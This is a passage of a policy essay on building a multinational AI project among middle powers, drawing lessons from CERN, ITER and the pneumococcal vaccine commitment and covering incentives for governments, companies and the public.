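Governments' most obvious demand is guaranteed access to the models. Abecassis and colleagues propose cheap access for member countries' firms, with licensing rights that could depend on what each country contributes. Members would share only the training. Each country could then run the finished model on its own machines, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a short version of the same argument on the OECD's AI website.

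Governments also want a share of the work, partly because hosting a site brings salaries and tax revenue. Brookings complains that EU countries still compete over who will host the computing centres, whose company will lead, and where the jobs and profits will go. Leicht expects hard bargaining over the headquarters and would spread the project across several cities, partly to recruit people who don't want to move.

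Governments have two security worries about joining. They want to keep their secrets from other members, and many fear losing American protection or American chips if they join a project that Washington dislikes. A treaty can address the first worry more easily. CERN's convention, for example, allows a member to withhold any information whose disclosure it thinks would harm its security.

Members want a say in decisions too, but not every contributor needs a vote. Leicht suggests that countries outside the core group could pay for guaranteed access to models one level below those full members get, without taking part in decisions.

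### How CERN won its members

CERN went from a public appeal to a treaty in force in under five years. Kowarski (1961) gives the history in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*. He advised one of the first diplomats to take up the idea and later ran one of the planning groups, so he was not a neutral source, but he reprints the agreements and the ratification dates.

Physicists were the first to push for a shared European laboratory. By 1947 a new particle accelerator in California was producing discoveries, and by about 1950 no European country seemed willing to pay to stay at the front of the field. Some of the physicists had advised a UN commission on atomic energy, where they learned to work with diplomats, including François de Rose of France.

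Raoul Dautry, who ran the French atomic energy commission, connected the physicists to politics. He was also a leader of the European Movement, which campaigned for joint institutions. In December 1949, at a cultural conference in Lausanne, he read out a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie proposing a European laboratory with more money than any national one.

De Broglie's 1949 message proposing a European laboratory did not mention nuclear physics. Governments were ready to spend on atomic energy but were also inclined to keep it secret and national. By June 1950 the organisers of what became CERN had settled on high-energy physics, which shared the appeal of atomic energy but was far enough from uranium fission to avoid the secrecy. Governments want to control frontier AI models themselves, so a joint AI laboratory would have trouble finding a field that is similarly attractive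 and open, though safety research might come closest.

In June 1950 the American Nobel laureate Isidor Rabi proposed a resolution at UNESCO's general conference in Florence. It authorised UNESCO to help set up regional laboratories and showed European governments that American scientists approved. It also gave Pierre Auger, the French physicist who ran UNESCO's natural science department, a mandate but not the money for a detailed study. Italy, France and Belgium soon pledged about $10,000 between them.

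Auger then chose physicists himself, with Edoardo Amaldi's help, instead of following the normal practice of asking governments to appoint official experts. The physicists reported to him personally, and he took care to pick people who knew what their own countries would accept. They met in May 1951 and proposed two machines: a very large accelerator to match any in the world, and a smaller, conventional one that would let Europeans start experiments sooner. When government delegates met in Paris that December, with de Rose as chair, they had a worked-out plan to consider. UNESCO had invited all its European members, but the countries of Eastern Europe did not reply.

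### Why the interim agreement came first

The consultants advised setting up a provisional organisation rather than going straight to a treaty. It would spend 12 to 18 months on planning and cost $200,000 to $250,000, less than 1% of the laboratory's first seven-year budget of $27 million.

Nine governments signed the interim agreement in Geneva on 15 February 1952, and Belgium and Norway had also signed by early May. The agreement ran for 18 months and required the new council to draft the permanent treaty. It took effect once five states had fully committed and promised contributions had reached $100,000. West Germany, the Netherlands and Yugoslavia signed without needing ratification, France ratified in April, and Sweden followed on 2 May. The council met three days later. Denmark contributed in kind instead of in cash, lending the council the physicist Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen.

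The interim stage needed only a small sum, which governments could approve quickly. It also gave them designs, cost estimates and a site to judge when they came to consider the treaty. The consultants hoped that governments would get used to working together and move towards larger commitments almost without noticing.

Britain behaved much as CERN's founders had hoped. It never signed the interim agreement, but attended as an observer and gave money as a gift. After Amaldi visited London in December 1952, the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research took a more active interest. Its head, Sir Ben Lockspeiser, took a leading part in the talks on the treaty and on national contributions, and later chaired the interim finance committee. Britain was the first country to ratify the treaty, in December 1953, and its 23.84% share of the budget was the joint largest, with France's.

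The interim council also settled the site while the stakes were low. Copenhagen, Geneva, Arnhem and Longjumeau, near Paris, all bid, and the planners sent each the same questionnaire. In October 1952 the council chose Geneva but left the theoretical work in Copenhagen for the first few years. Some Genevans objected, and the local authorities, led by cantonal councillor Albert Picot, campaigned to persuade them. The canton held a referendum in June 1953, according to CERN's *1954*, and Kowarski says the supporters won over 70% of the vote.

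Twelve states agreed the final treaty creating CERN in Paris, and most signed it on 1 July 1953. It would take effect once seven had ratified it, provided that they included Switzerland and together paid at least 75% of the budget. The Montreal Protocol later used a similar double threshold, based on both the number of members and their weight. For CERN, the budget requirement mattered more than the number of members. Seven countries, including Switzerland, had ratified by 19 July 1954, but they accounted for only 44.5% of the budget. Adding France or West Germany alone would not have raised the total to 75%. Both deposited their ratifications on 29 September, and CERN legally came into existence that day.

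In the fifteen months between signature and ratification, CERN's organisers hired scientists, set up workshops at Geneva airport and, in May 1954, began digging at the site. Kowarski admits that all this would have been wasted if ratification had failed. But they had spent only about 3.7 million Swiss francs since May 1952, against an estimated seven-year cost of 130 million.

Kowarski attributes CERN's success to an ambitious and sharply defined goal, scientists who took part in the planning from the start, and a willingness to begin cheaply before the legal work was complete. An AI project could copy all three, and the cheap start could matter more for AI than it did for physics. During CERN's interim stage, American physicists invented a better way to focus particle beams, and before construction began the planners more than doubled their target energy. AI changes faster than accelerators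 did, so a treaty that fixed the design at the start would soon be out of date.

### The fight over ITER's site

ITER's members left the choice of site until after they had a final design. In December 2003 they met near Washington to choose between Cadarache, in southern France, and Rokkasho, in northern Japan. According to Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005), China and Russia supported the European site, while the United States and South Korea supported the Japanese one, which left a three–three tie. Either side could have tried to win 4–2 by persuading one more member, but ITER (2025), in its own history of the dispute, explains that such a decision was undesirable for a project that depended on everyone's cooperation.

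The talks lasted eighteen months. In November 2004 the European Union suggested that it could build the reactor with only China and Russia, which ITER describes as part threat and part real possibility. Ministers and heads of state then became involved, and the six members agreed on Cadarache as the site in Moscow on 28 June 2005. The leader of ITER's international team said that Japan gave way because it wanted the project to happen and another delay would have damaged it.

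Japan did well out of the agreement. *France Designated as ITER Site* (2005) sets out the main terms:

- Europe, as host, would pay 50% of the construction cost plus the cost of preparing the site, and the other five members 10% each.
- Europe would buy components from Japan worth a tenth of its own contribution.
- Japan would supply 20% of the staff, twice its share of the cost, and nominate the director-general.
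- If the members later built a demonstration reactor together, it would go to Japan.

Japan would also manufacture most of its own contribution at home, so it would pay for 10% of the reactor and build about 15% of it. *Lengthy ITER dispute concludes in favour of France*, in Times Higher Education, reports that Europe also agreed to help fund fusion research in Japan, at up to 8% of ITER's construction cost. Physics World put that contribution at €339 million. Europe also had to settle an internal dispute, because Spain had offered a site at Vandellós. Varandas reports that Spain got the first European deputy director's post and the agency that manages Europe's contribution to ITER, which is in Barcelona.

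Delay would be more expensive in AI. If costs grow at the rate Abecassis and colleagues project, a leading training run would cost nearly four times as much by the end of an eighteen-month argument over a site. CERN avoided such a fight partly because it compared the bids before anyone had committed much money. It also had less to share out than ITER, which promised each member's industry a part in a technology that might become very valuable.

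### What sharing out the work cost

ITER says that its members make about 90% of their contributions in kind, as components, systems or buildings, so that every member gains experience of fusion manufacturing. Varandas adds the more political reasons that members wanted to spend their money at home and that some did not want to pay the high industrial costs of Europe and Japan.

Nearly every ITER member asked for work on nearly every part of the reactor, which raised the price. Whenever a new country joined, the members had to renegotiate who would make what. The central organisation was responsible for the reactor, but agencies in each member's territory held the money and placed the contracts. Scientific American's *Nuclear Fusion Project Struggles to Put the Pieces Together* reports technical director Rem Haange's account that when he arrived in 2011, nobody could finish designing the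 main building because the agencies had not supplied any data on the equipment it had to hold.

The concessions on jobs, which had kept governments in the project in 2005, caused trouble as well. Members wanted to be represented in senior management, so the first director-general had six deputies besides a principal deputy, and had little say in choosing them. *Turmoil at ITER continues* (Physics Today, 2014) quotes an outside review warning that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". The second director-general, who was also Japanese, said that he had sometimes been unable to appoint the best people regardless of nationality. The council's chairman replied that the director-general could have done so, but hadn't always resisted political pressure. By 2014 these problems were helping to drive the United States out, and Senator Dianne Feinstein threatened to remove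 the American contribution from the next year's budget.

In 2005, ITER's members expected to complete the reactor by 2015. Nuclear Engineering International reported in July 2026 that substantial research would start in 2034 and full operation in 2039. Cost estimates rose from €5 billion in 2001 to about €15 billion in 2010, and Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that the 2024 schedule adds another €5 billion. The director-general would not give a total because the in-kind system makes it too complicated to calculate.

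Sharing out the work explains only part of this. Varandas also blames rising commodity prices and early estimates made by researchers instead of manufacturers, and the pandemic added further delays. Some of the worst defects were in steel sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel, which arrived so distorted that the gaps between them reached two centimetres. Engineers had to lift a 440-tonne module back out of the pit to repair it. These defects might have occurred with a single supplier, but factories in South Korea and Europe had each made some of the sections, and Varandas had warned in 2012 that splitting components between members would make them harder to fit together.

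He recommends that future projects buy the core of the machine with cash and accept in-kind contributions only for the supporting systems, with one member responsible for each component. Members should all join at the same time, and any latecomer should pay entirely in cash. CERN came closer to this, since its treaty had members pay in money, normally in Swiss francs.

An AI project could divide its spending along similar lines. The training cluster is the core of the project. It works best in one place or a few, and a single management should buy it with pooled cash. The computers that run the finished model for users can be in every member country, because demand for them grows with the number of users there. Governments could then have contracts and data centres at home without breaking up the training cluster, which has to work as a unit.

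### The case for joining instead of buying

A finance minister will ask why the country shouldn't simply buy American models. Abecassis and colleagues answer with a comparison of four strategies.

| Strategy | Close to the frontier? | Control over the model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Yes, but several months behind | Weak: the supplier can cut access | Low at first |
| Adopt open models | Over six months behind | Better, but some dependence remains | Low |
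| Fund a national firm | No | Partial: foreign investors may own much of it | High for each country |
| Join a multinational project | Achievable by pooling resources | Strong: members govern it together | Shared |

They conclude that only the joint project can reach the frontier and protect sovereignty at a manageable cost. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they judge the other strategies by their current performance and the joint project by its potential. Their case also depends on several claims that critics dispute.

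Their claim that foreign suppliers can cut a country off, made in November 2025, has held up best. Seven months later, a US directive interrupted access to Anthropic's models. Leicht argues that the American government acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and did not seriously consider the effect on its allies. If he is right, a country can't protect itself just by staying on good terms with Washington. Abecassis and colleagues point out that governments are also more exposed than companies, because a company can change supplier, while citizens can't opt out of the tax office or the health service.

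A country may not need a frontier model at all. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026), a commentary from the British defence think tank, argues that near-frontier models are good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping, and that countries gain most from AI by using it widely. It proposes a partnership between Britain and Canada, later open to allies in Europe and Asia. The partnership would fund defence products that are nearly ready for use, buy AI jointly under shared standards, test systems together, including in war games, and make it easier for specialists to move between the two governments. This would cost far less than building a frontier model and could start sooner.

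A country that puts AI into its hospitals and armed forces has more to lose if the supplier withdraws. RUSI counts London-based Google DeepMind among Britain's strengths, but an American company owns it. A deployment strategy therefore needs a fallback. Open models are the obvious candidate, since nobody can remotely switch off a model that runs on a government's own machines. Abecassis and colleagues object that some licences forbid military use and that security agencies may stop companies from releasing the best models. They also expected the gap between open and closed models to grow. But in September 2026 Brookings still described Chinese open models as near the frontier and very cheap to obtain, and saw this as a reason not to spend heavily on another general-purpose model.

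The critics agree most about money. Brookings says no coalition of middle powers could come close to matching American spending. Abecassis and colleagues reply that a coalition doesn't need to, citing DeepSeek and Mistral. Leicht thinks the low training costs often quoted for Chinese models are misleading because they usually cover only the final training run. A serious developer also needs computing power for experiments, later stages of training, and the AI agents that now do much of a laboratory's work.

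Leicht estimates that a project that could reach the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years. Chips and data centres would take $275–300 billion, and staff $65 billion. He sets aside another $80 billion for what he calls bribes, such as energy subsidies and payments to regions that host data centres, to keep voters and industries from turning against the project. He says he is no expert on chips and claims only to have the right order of magnitude, but even half his total would far exceed anything governments have offered.

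Abecassis and colleagues relied on European plans for five gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. Those plans have also been delayed, and the first sites are now due in 2028. Five such sites would hold perhaps a sixth of the three million chips that Leicht thinks a frontier project needs.

### Are half-measures worth buying?

Abecassis and colleagues say that the investment would still bring researchers home, produce useful data and teach governments how to use AI even if the project fell short of the frontier. Leicht argues that a second-best model would be of little use. If the United States withholds its best models, he says, a project that trails a few months behind will have nothing to copy. If the United States keeps selling them, countries would do better to import them and spend the money on using them well.

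His argument leaves out the cases in between, such as the June 2026 suspension, which was sudden and temporary. A country with a slightly weaker model of its own could have kept its most important services running until access returned. Leicht grants that a follower gives its owners secure access where the frontier doesn't matter and slightly weakens American developers' bargaining position. Governments buy this kind of insurance in other fields, and offering it to a finance minister is probably more honest than offering parity with the United States. But they would have to keep paying for it, since without updates the model would soon fall too far behind to be a substitute. Leicht's argument would be much stronger if the restrictions became permanent.

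National firms are also a weaker option than their governments hope, though not a hopeless one. According to official South Korean figures cited by Brookings, the country produced eight notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Four more Korean models joined the list in the first half of 2026. These models don't match the best American and Chinese ones, which supports the comparison in the table, but South Korea may still see little reason to merge its programme with anyone else's.

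### Which governments would say yes

Leicht expects the European Union, Canada and Australia to be the likeliest members of a frontier project. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably commit, because of their ties to the United States and their need for its security guarantees. The United States could also lure members away one at a time, for instance by offering a country data centres and an exemption from export controls. To prevent this, he would have members make most of their contributions of money and facilities at the start, on terms that stop a country that leaves early from taking them back. He also suggests that the coalition threaten to withhold chip-making machines and materials if the United States blocks it from buying chips. Brookings thinks such threats would invite the confrontation that middle powers should avoid.

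Brookings proposes a coalition for industrial AI that would begin with a joint project between Japan and South Korea around Noetra, the Japanese programme, and then add members. This would challenge American companies much less directly than a frontier project, so the two countries could join at less risk to their alliances with the United States. A narrower goal can therefore attract governments that would avoid a frontier project.

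Even so, the United States may object. Japan, South Korea and the EU have signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Brookings reports that a draft State Department letter, which came to light in August 2026, said members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's. Reuters, which obtained the letter, could not establish whether the department would send it. The likely target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the draft did not name China, and a foreign ministry could easily read it as a warning against a middle-power laboratory. Ministers will probably ask about it, and the question will be easier to answer if the project works openly with American suppliers than if it sets out to replace them.

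## Winning over companies

Governments can join a shared AI project for security or prestige, but a company's directors have to justify joining to shareholders. Organisers therefore need to show how joining would affect the company's sales, costs or legal risks. These effects depend on what the company sells, so an offer that attracts one kind of company may put off another.

### Four kinds of company

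A shared project cannot match the budgets of frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already have the models and many of the researchers, but it can offer them common rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, commits the company to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees and asks governments to require this of its competitors. DuPont was in roughly the same position when it supported international limits on CFCs that would also bind its competitors.

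The leading developers disagree about who should enforce the rules. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposes the only one of the three bodies that foreign governments could join, a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

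Developers could also save money by sharing the cost of safety and security. Brundage suggests a joint venture in which companies share a site, government-supplied power and guards while each keeps its own chips. He adds that a single developer has little leverage to get Nvidia to make its chips more secure when everyone is competing for supply.

Organisers can also influence AI companies through their staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had won them over. He says that after a few of these conversations, the other companies took much more interest in the practice. Amodei runs Anthropic and the story flatters it, but organisers who can persuade a company's researchers may not need to start with its chief executive.

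Chip and cloud suppliers want sales. Nvidia gains from any new cluster, including a government's, and loses if development slows. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the September warnings about AI irresponsible, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Brundage thinks chip makers could profit from some kinds of oversight. Companies now either sell advanced chips to an untrusted country in return for a signed promise or don't sell them at all. Chips with location trackers and tamper-proof identifiers might allow a third option. Huang would need Washington to firmly promise to relax export controls in return.

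A shared laboratory would be a customer for cloud companies if it rented their machines, but it would compete with them if it built its own to escape American suppliers. Companies challenging the market leaders have less to lose, which may help explain why AMD, Nvidia's rival, is among the funders of the European initiative, along with the German cloud company Schwarz Digits.

Many smaller developers cannot afford enough computing power, so a shared cluster with time set aside for them would be a strong attraction. But a shared laboratory that trained its own general model would use public money to compete with them. Smaller developers also want a say in the rules. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

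Industrial users, such as manufacturers, hospitals and energy companies, want AI that works reliably and that no foreign government can switch off. They rarely take part in debates about frontier AI, so organisers have to ask them what they want.

### The Franco-German dialogue

France and Germany consulted companies through an AI Industry Executives' Dialogue between January 2025 and April 2026. The French embassy in Berlin started it, and public research institutes ran it, mainly Inria in France and Fraunhofer in Germany. Fraunhofer (2025) describes a meeting in Berlin where more than 40 people agreed on priorities such as computing infrastructure, regulation, energy and skills, followed by workshops for separate industries that brought over 100 company representatives together with AI suppliers and academics. Participants in each workshop listed uses for AI in their field, sketched joint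 projects and named the obstacles.

One participant, a manager at the eyewear and lens company EssilorLuxottica, wanted a clear, quick process for approving medical devices that use AI. Another, the commercial head of the broadcaster RTL Germany, objected to platforms that train models on RTL's journalism without consent or payment.

The institutes gave their report to the two economy ministries on 17 April 2026. Fraunhofer lists the report's seven areas of action: computing infrastructure, sovereignty and regulation, healthcare, manufacturing, media, energy, and farming and food. The proposals include specialised language models for the energy industry and help with technical costs for smaller manufacturers. The list does not include general-purpose frontier models, which supports the argument that a middle-power project should focus on industrial AI.

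The organisers wanted the report to feed into a planned AI project under an EU scheme for "important projects of common European interest", which lets governments jointly subsidise cross-border work that state-aid rules would otherwise restrict. Fifteen months of consultation produced agreed priorities and a route to public money, but Fraunhofer reports no sums that companies promised to spend. The report probably overstates industry's enthusiasm, because the participants volunteered and the institutes that ran the dialogue do the kind of research it recommended funding. Organisers would learn more by asking each company at the end of the consultation how much it would buy, at what price and on what conditions.

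### What companies fear

Developers worry first about their trade secrets. A project can lock a model's weights in a secure building, but people who leave take their knowledge of the training methods with them. Brundage proposes dividing these methods among teams, so that one leaker or defector can reveal only part of them. He admits that too much division might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project, and suggests a trial first.

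Companies also fear being bound by rules that don't bind their rivals. If three developers delay a model for six months of tests and a fourth doesn't, the fourth may take their customers. National law can solve this only for the companies it covers. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr have proposed that middle powers admit AI companies to their combined markets only after pre-release testing and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Such a rule would apply to any American or Chinese developer that wanted to sell there.

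Antitrust law is another obstacle. The American Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree on restricting output, and an agreement to release models more slowly can look like that. The three leading developers ran into this problem as soon as they began to cooperate openly.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American standards body, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. He modeled it on FINRA, the private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that members' fees fund FINRA and that the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it.

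Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing an AI safety standards body before Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days after the essay. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* quotes a blog post by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who promised a voluntary effort "with or without government support". He said industry standards would complement mandatory federal safeguards rather than replace them.

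Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they were going ahead without it and hoped to launch their group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a draft White House order had failed to win enough support inside the administration.

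李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, covers the same report in more detail for Chinese readers. Huang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had publicly opposed the draft order, and the White House then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves first. The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how developers should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also run tests, which the US Commerce Department's AI centre already does. Candidates for the authority's leadership included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but the group had not approached everyone on its list.

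Meta and many open-source developers would probably escape the first round of evaluations, though the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. The FINRA comparison is weakest here, because American law requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, while a developer could ignore the new authority. The founders would then be bound by rules that their rivals didn't have to follow, which is the situation companies most want to avoid.

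Critics think that the founders would still gain from it. Gomez argued that the leading laboratories could protect their lead by writing the rules for everyone else. ARI, a Washington advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that developers should advise on standards but only government should set them, and that compliance must be mandatory. A more open alternative already exists. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited industry, government, academics and civil society to write a framework by consensus. But consensus is slow, and the developers wanted something within months.

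Amodei had answered a similar charge in August. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies. His reply is fair for legislation that exempts small companies, but less convincing for a private body whose founders choose its leaders and decide which models count as frontier.

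A parallel effort has since moved faster. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump on internal monitoring, internal verification teams, outside auditors and board oversight. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the accord had no deadlines or penalties and asked for less than several signatories had publicly demanded. Meta and Nvidia, which had opposed a new regulator, could accept those terms.

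The six companies met officials again on 3 December and promised to hire an outside auditor and publish a plan for technical controls by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the White House statement. The companies may have to choose auditors before the authority that would certify the auditors exists.

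### Antitrust clearance

Governments can offer companies legal protection for cooperating, which costs the treasury nothing. Developers disagree about how much protection they need. Amodei suggested that Washington consider an exemption for safety cooperation, while Lehane thought none was necessary, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

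Regulators were unimpressed. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." The Justice Department's antitrust chief offered to meet any lab with a concern and pointed to a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, under which companies could usually share technical information about threats as long as they did not share prices, output or business plans.

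The same reasoning covers shared warnings about model flaws, malicious users and incidents, and probably joint testing. It doesn't cover agreements about release dates, training budgets or the pace of development, decisions that competition law protects. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In July, Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill to create a narrow exemption for sharing threat information, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*.

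The easier forms of clearance protect companies least. Guidance and review letters show how federal agencies intend to act, but state governments and private plaintiffs can still sue. On 18 September a private plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged pact to slow development. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *The Buist lawsuit*, considers the theory credible but thinks it will be hard to show that consumers have already suffered harm.

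Congress could give stronger protection, but critics would fight it. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request a ruse. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still inviting contributors to debate whether a coordinated slowdown needs any special protection.

A joint laboratory would need less antitrust clearance than an agreement to slow AI development. Under the US National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against the harm to competition instead of condemning it outright. If the partners notify the authorities, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that the Act only partially protects agreements about the pace of development. Organisers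 would do well to keep research and any limits on development in separate agreements, so that a legal challenge to the limits doesn't endanger the laboratory. They would also need clearance in every large market where their members compete, since an American exemption doesn't apply in Europe.

### Early access, patents, matched money and board seats

Early access to a project's models appeals most to industrial users and least to frontier developers, who already have better models. If the project's models are far behind the frontier, early access offers members little beyond security of supply. Companies left out may also complain about the members' head start.

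A patent pool lets members use one another's inventions without negotiating separate licences. The United States pushed aircraft makers into one in 1917, when disputes over the Wright brothers' and Glenn Curtiss's patents were holding up production. Pools work where patents are the obstacle, but in frontier AI the most valuable knowledge is secret, and patenting it would require publishing it. A pool would therefore need members to share methods they have good reason to hide. The usual compromise in joint research is that each member keeps what it brings and all may use what they invent together. Members then argue over which is which, so it helps to record what each one is bringing before work begins.

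Under matched funding, a government adds money in proportion to what companies put in. This shows which companies are serious, but it favours those with cash and may pay them for what they would have done anyway. Matching can also overvalue contributions in kind. If a cloud company provides computing time that has a list price of €100 million but costs it €50 million, a government that matches the list price puts in twice what the company spent. Organisers can avoid this by matching the audited cost or by matching only cash.

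Organisers can offer a company a board seat without spending anything at first, and the seat gives the company early notice of rules and some control over its secrets. But a company that helps to govern an inspectorate has a say in judging its own conduct, and its representative on the board also owes a duty to shareholders, who may want a different decision. Board seats are safer in a laboratory than in an oversight body, though companies can come to dominate a laboratory too. Organisers can often satisfy a company with a place on a technical committee, where it can contribute expertise but has no vote on money or enforcement.

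### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

Guaranteed purchases are the most powerful incentive because they offer a company revenue in exchange for a product. The best-documented case is the advance market commitment for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a leading cause of fatal pneumonia in children. Companies had little reason to build factories to supply countries that could not pay much, and they feared that once the factories were built, buyers would push the price down to the cost of production.

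In 2009 five governments and a foundation legally committed $1.5 billion to a vaccine fund. Italy gave $635 million, Britain $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the Gates Foundation $50 million each. The World Bank guaranteed the payments, so companies did not have to rely on the donors' future budgets. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, and the countries receiving the vaccine paid the ordinary price, which the contracts capped at $3.50 a dose. The fund added $3.50 a dose for early doses, bringing the price to $7.

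Donors aimed for 200 million doses a year. A company that promised to supply a share of that amount for ten years was allotted the same share of the fund, but received the money only as it delivered the doses. GSK and Pfizer signed the first contracts in 2010, for 30 million doses a year each.

| One contract for 30 million doses a year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Share of the 200 million target | 15% |
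| Share of the $1.5 billion fund | $225 million |
| Doses sold at $7.00 | about 64 million |
| Doses sold at no more than $3.50 | about 236 million |
| Maximum revenue over ten years | $1.275 billion |
| Average price per dose | $4.25 |

The company earned the higher price for a little over two years, which helped pay for its factory, and then had to keep supplying the vaccine at the lower price. An independent committee decided which vaccines qualified. Each had to cover the strains that caused at least 60% of serious cases in the region concerned.

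The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that more than 150 million children had received the vaccine, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the global rate about five years sooner than it did for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no advance market commitment. This suggests that the commitment helped, but it isn't conclusive because the two vaccines differed in other ways. Kremer had also helped to develop the idea of such commitments, so he was not a neutral reviewer.

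The scheme's first contracts covered less than a third of the target, and supply fell short of demand for several years. Médecins Sans Frontières objected that most of the money went to two large companies whose vaccines were already on or near the market. The Serum Institute of India, a cheaper producer, won a contract only in 2020, when little of the fund was left. The commitment therefore did more to get factories built than to encourage new research or new companies.

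### A purchase commitment for AI

An AI version would be most useful for products that developers can nearly make already, such as models for hospitals, factories or tax offices. The contract would first have to define the product. General benchmarks quickly stop being useful, so the buyers would do better to write secret tests based on their own work and have an independent committee run them. They would also have to state what control they want. If they want protection against a foreign cut-off, the supplier must let them run the model on their own machines and keep using it if the supplier withdraws. An American company could meet those terms, so the buyers should decide before publishing them whether they would be content with an American supplier.

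The quality standard has to rise over time, because a model from 2026 will be nearly worthless by 2036, whereas a vaccine dose is as good in the contract's tenth year as in its first. Payment could depend on each new version staying within, say, nine months of the best model on sale, with a new test every year. The price would also have to change, because a ten-year cap like the vaccine's $3.50 would soon exceed the market price if computing became cheaper. The contract could tie the price to what comparable models cost.

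Suppliers would also need to promise capacity and pay a penalty if they failed to deliver it, which might have eased the vaccine shortage. Reserving part of the fund for companies that qualify later would give smaller developers a reason to keep trying. They would still struggle to pay for the work before delivery unless they could borrow against the promised money, so they might also need a grant or time on a shared cluster.

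Finally, buyers would have to commit enough money. The whole vaccine fund would barely have paid for one leading training run at the 2026 price that Abecassis and colleagues projected, with nothing left for a cluster. EU public authorities could afford far more, since half a percent of their roughly €2 trillion in annual purchases is €10 billion. But thousands of ministries, hospitals and town halls control that spending. Someone would have to persuade them to sign a joint contract before the product exists, and an institution as creditworthy as the World Bank would have to guarantee their payments.

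## Consulting the public and outside groups before launch

Organisers of a shared AI project can negotiate with governments and companies because their representatives have the authority to sign an agreement. Nobody has that authority for the public, or for the charities, unions, researchers and people living near data centres who could help or block the project. Organisers can only consult these groups, asking for their views but making the decision themselves.

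The most practical reason to consult is to find objections while they are still easy to address. A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, usually chosen by lot, who study a question and vote on recommendations. A Scottish assembly on AI called for a law requiring a public benefit when private companies use health data, according to the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. In its report, the assembly also suggested that new commercial data centres in Scotland set up trusts to benefit the communities that host them. Anyone planning a training cluster and a model for hospitals would want to know both before choosing a site or signing a data contract. Consultation can also show which of the payments that Leicht budgets for voters and host regions people would want.

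Outsiders also improve designs because they know things officials don't. A nurse can say which hospital records are unreliable, and a grid engineer can say which town has no spare power.

The third aim, consent, is harder to measure. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* argues that AI governance will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash unless the people affected help to shape it. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that has studied these methods closely, adds that participation builds trust and reaches the "silent majority". But consent cannot be the aim of every exercise, because organisers who need approval will be tempted to ask a question that allows no other answer.

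### When an answer can still change something

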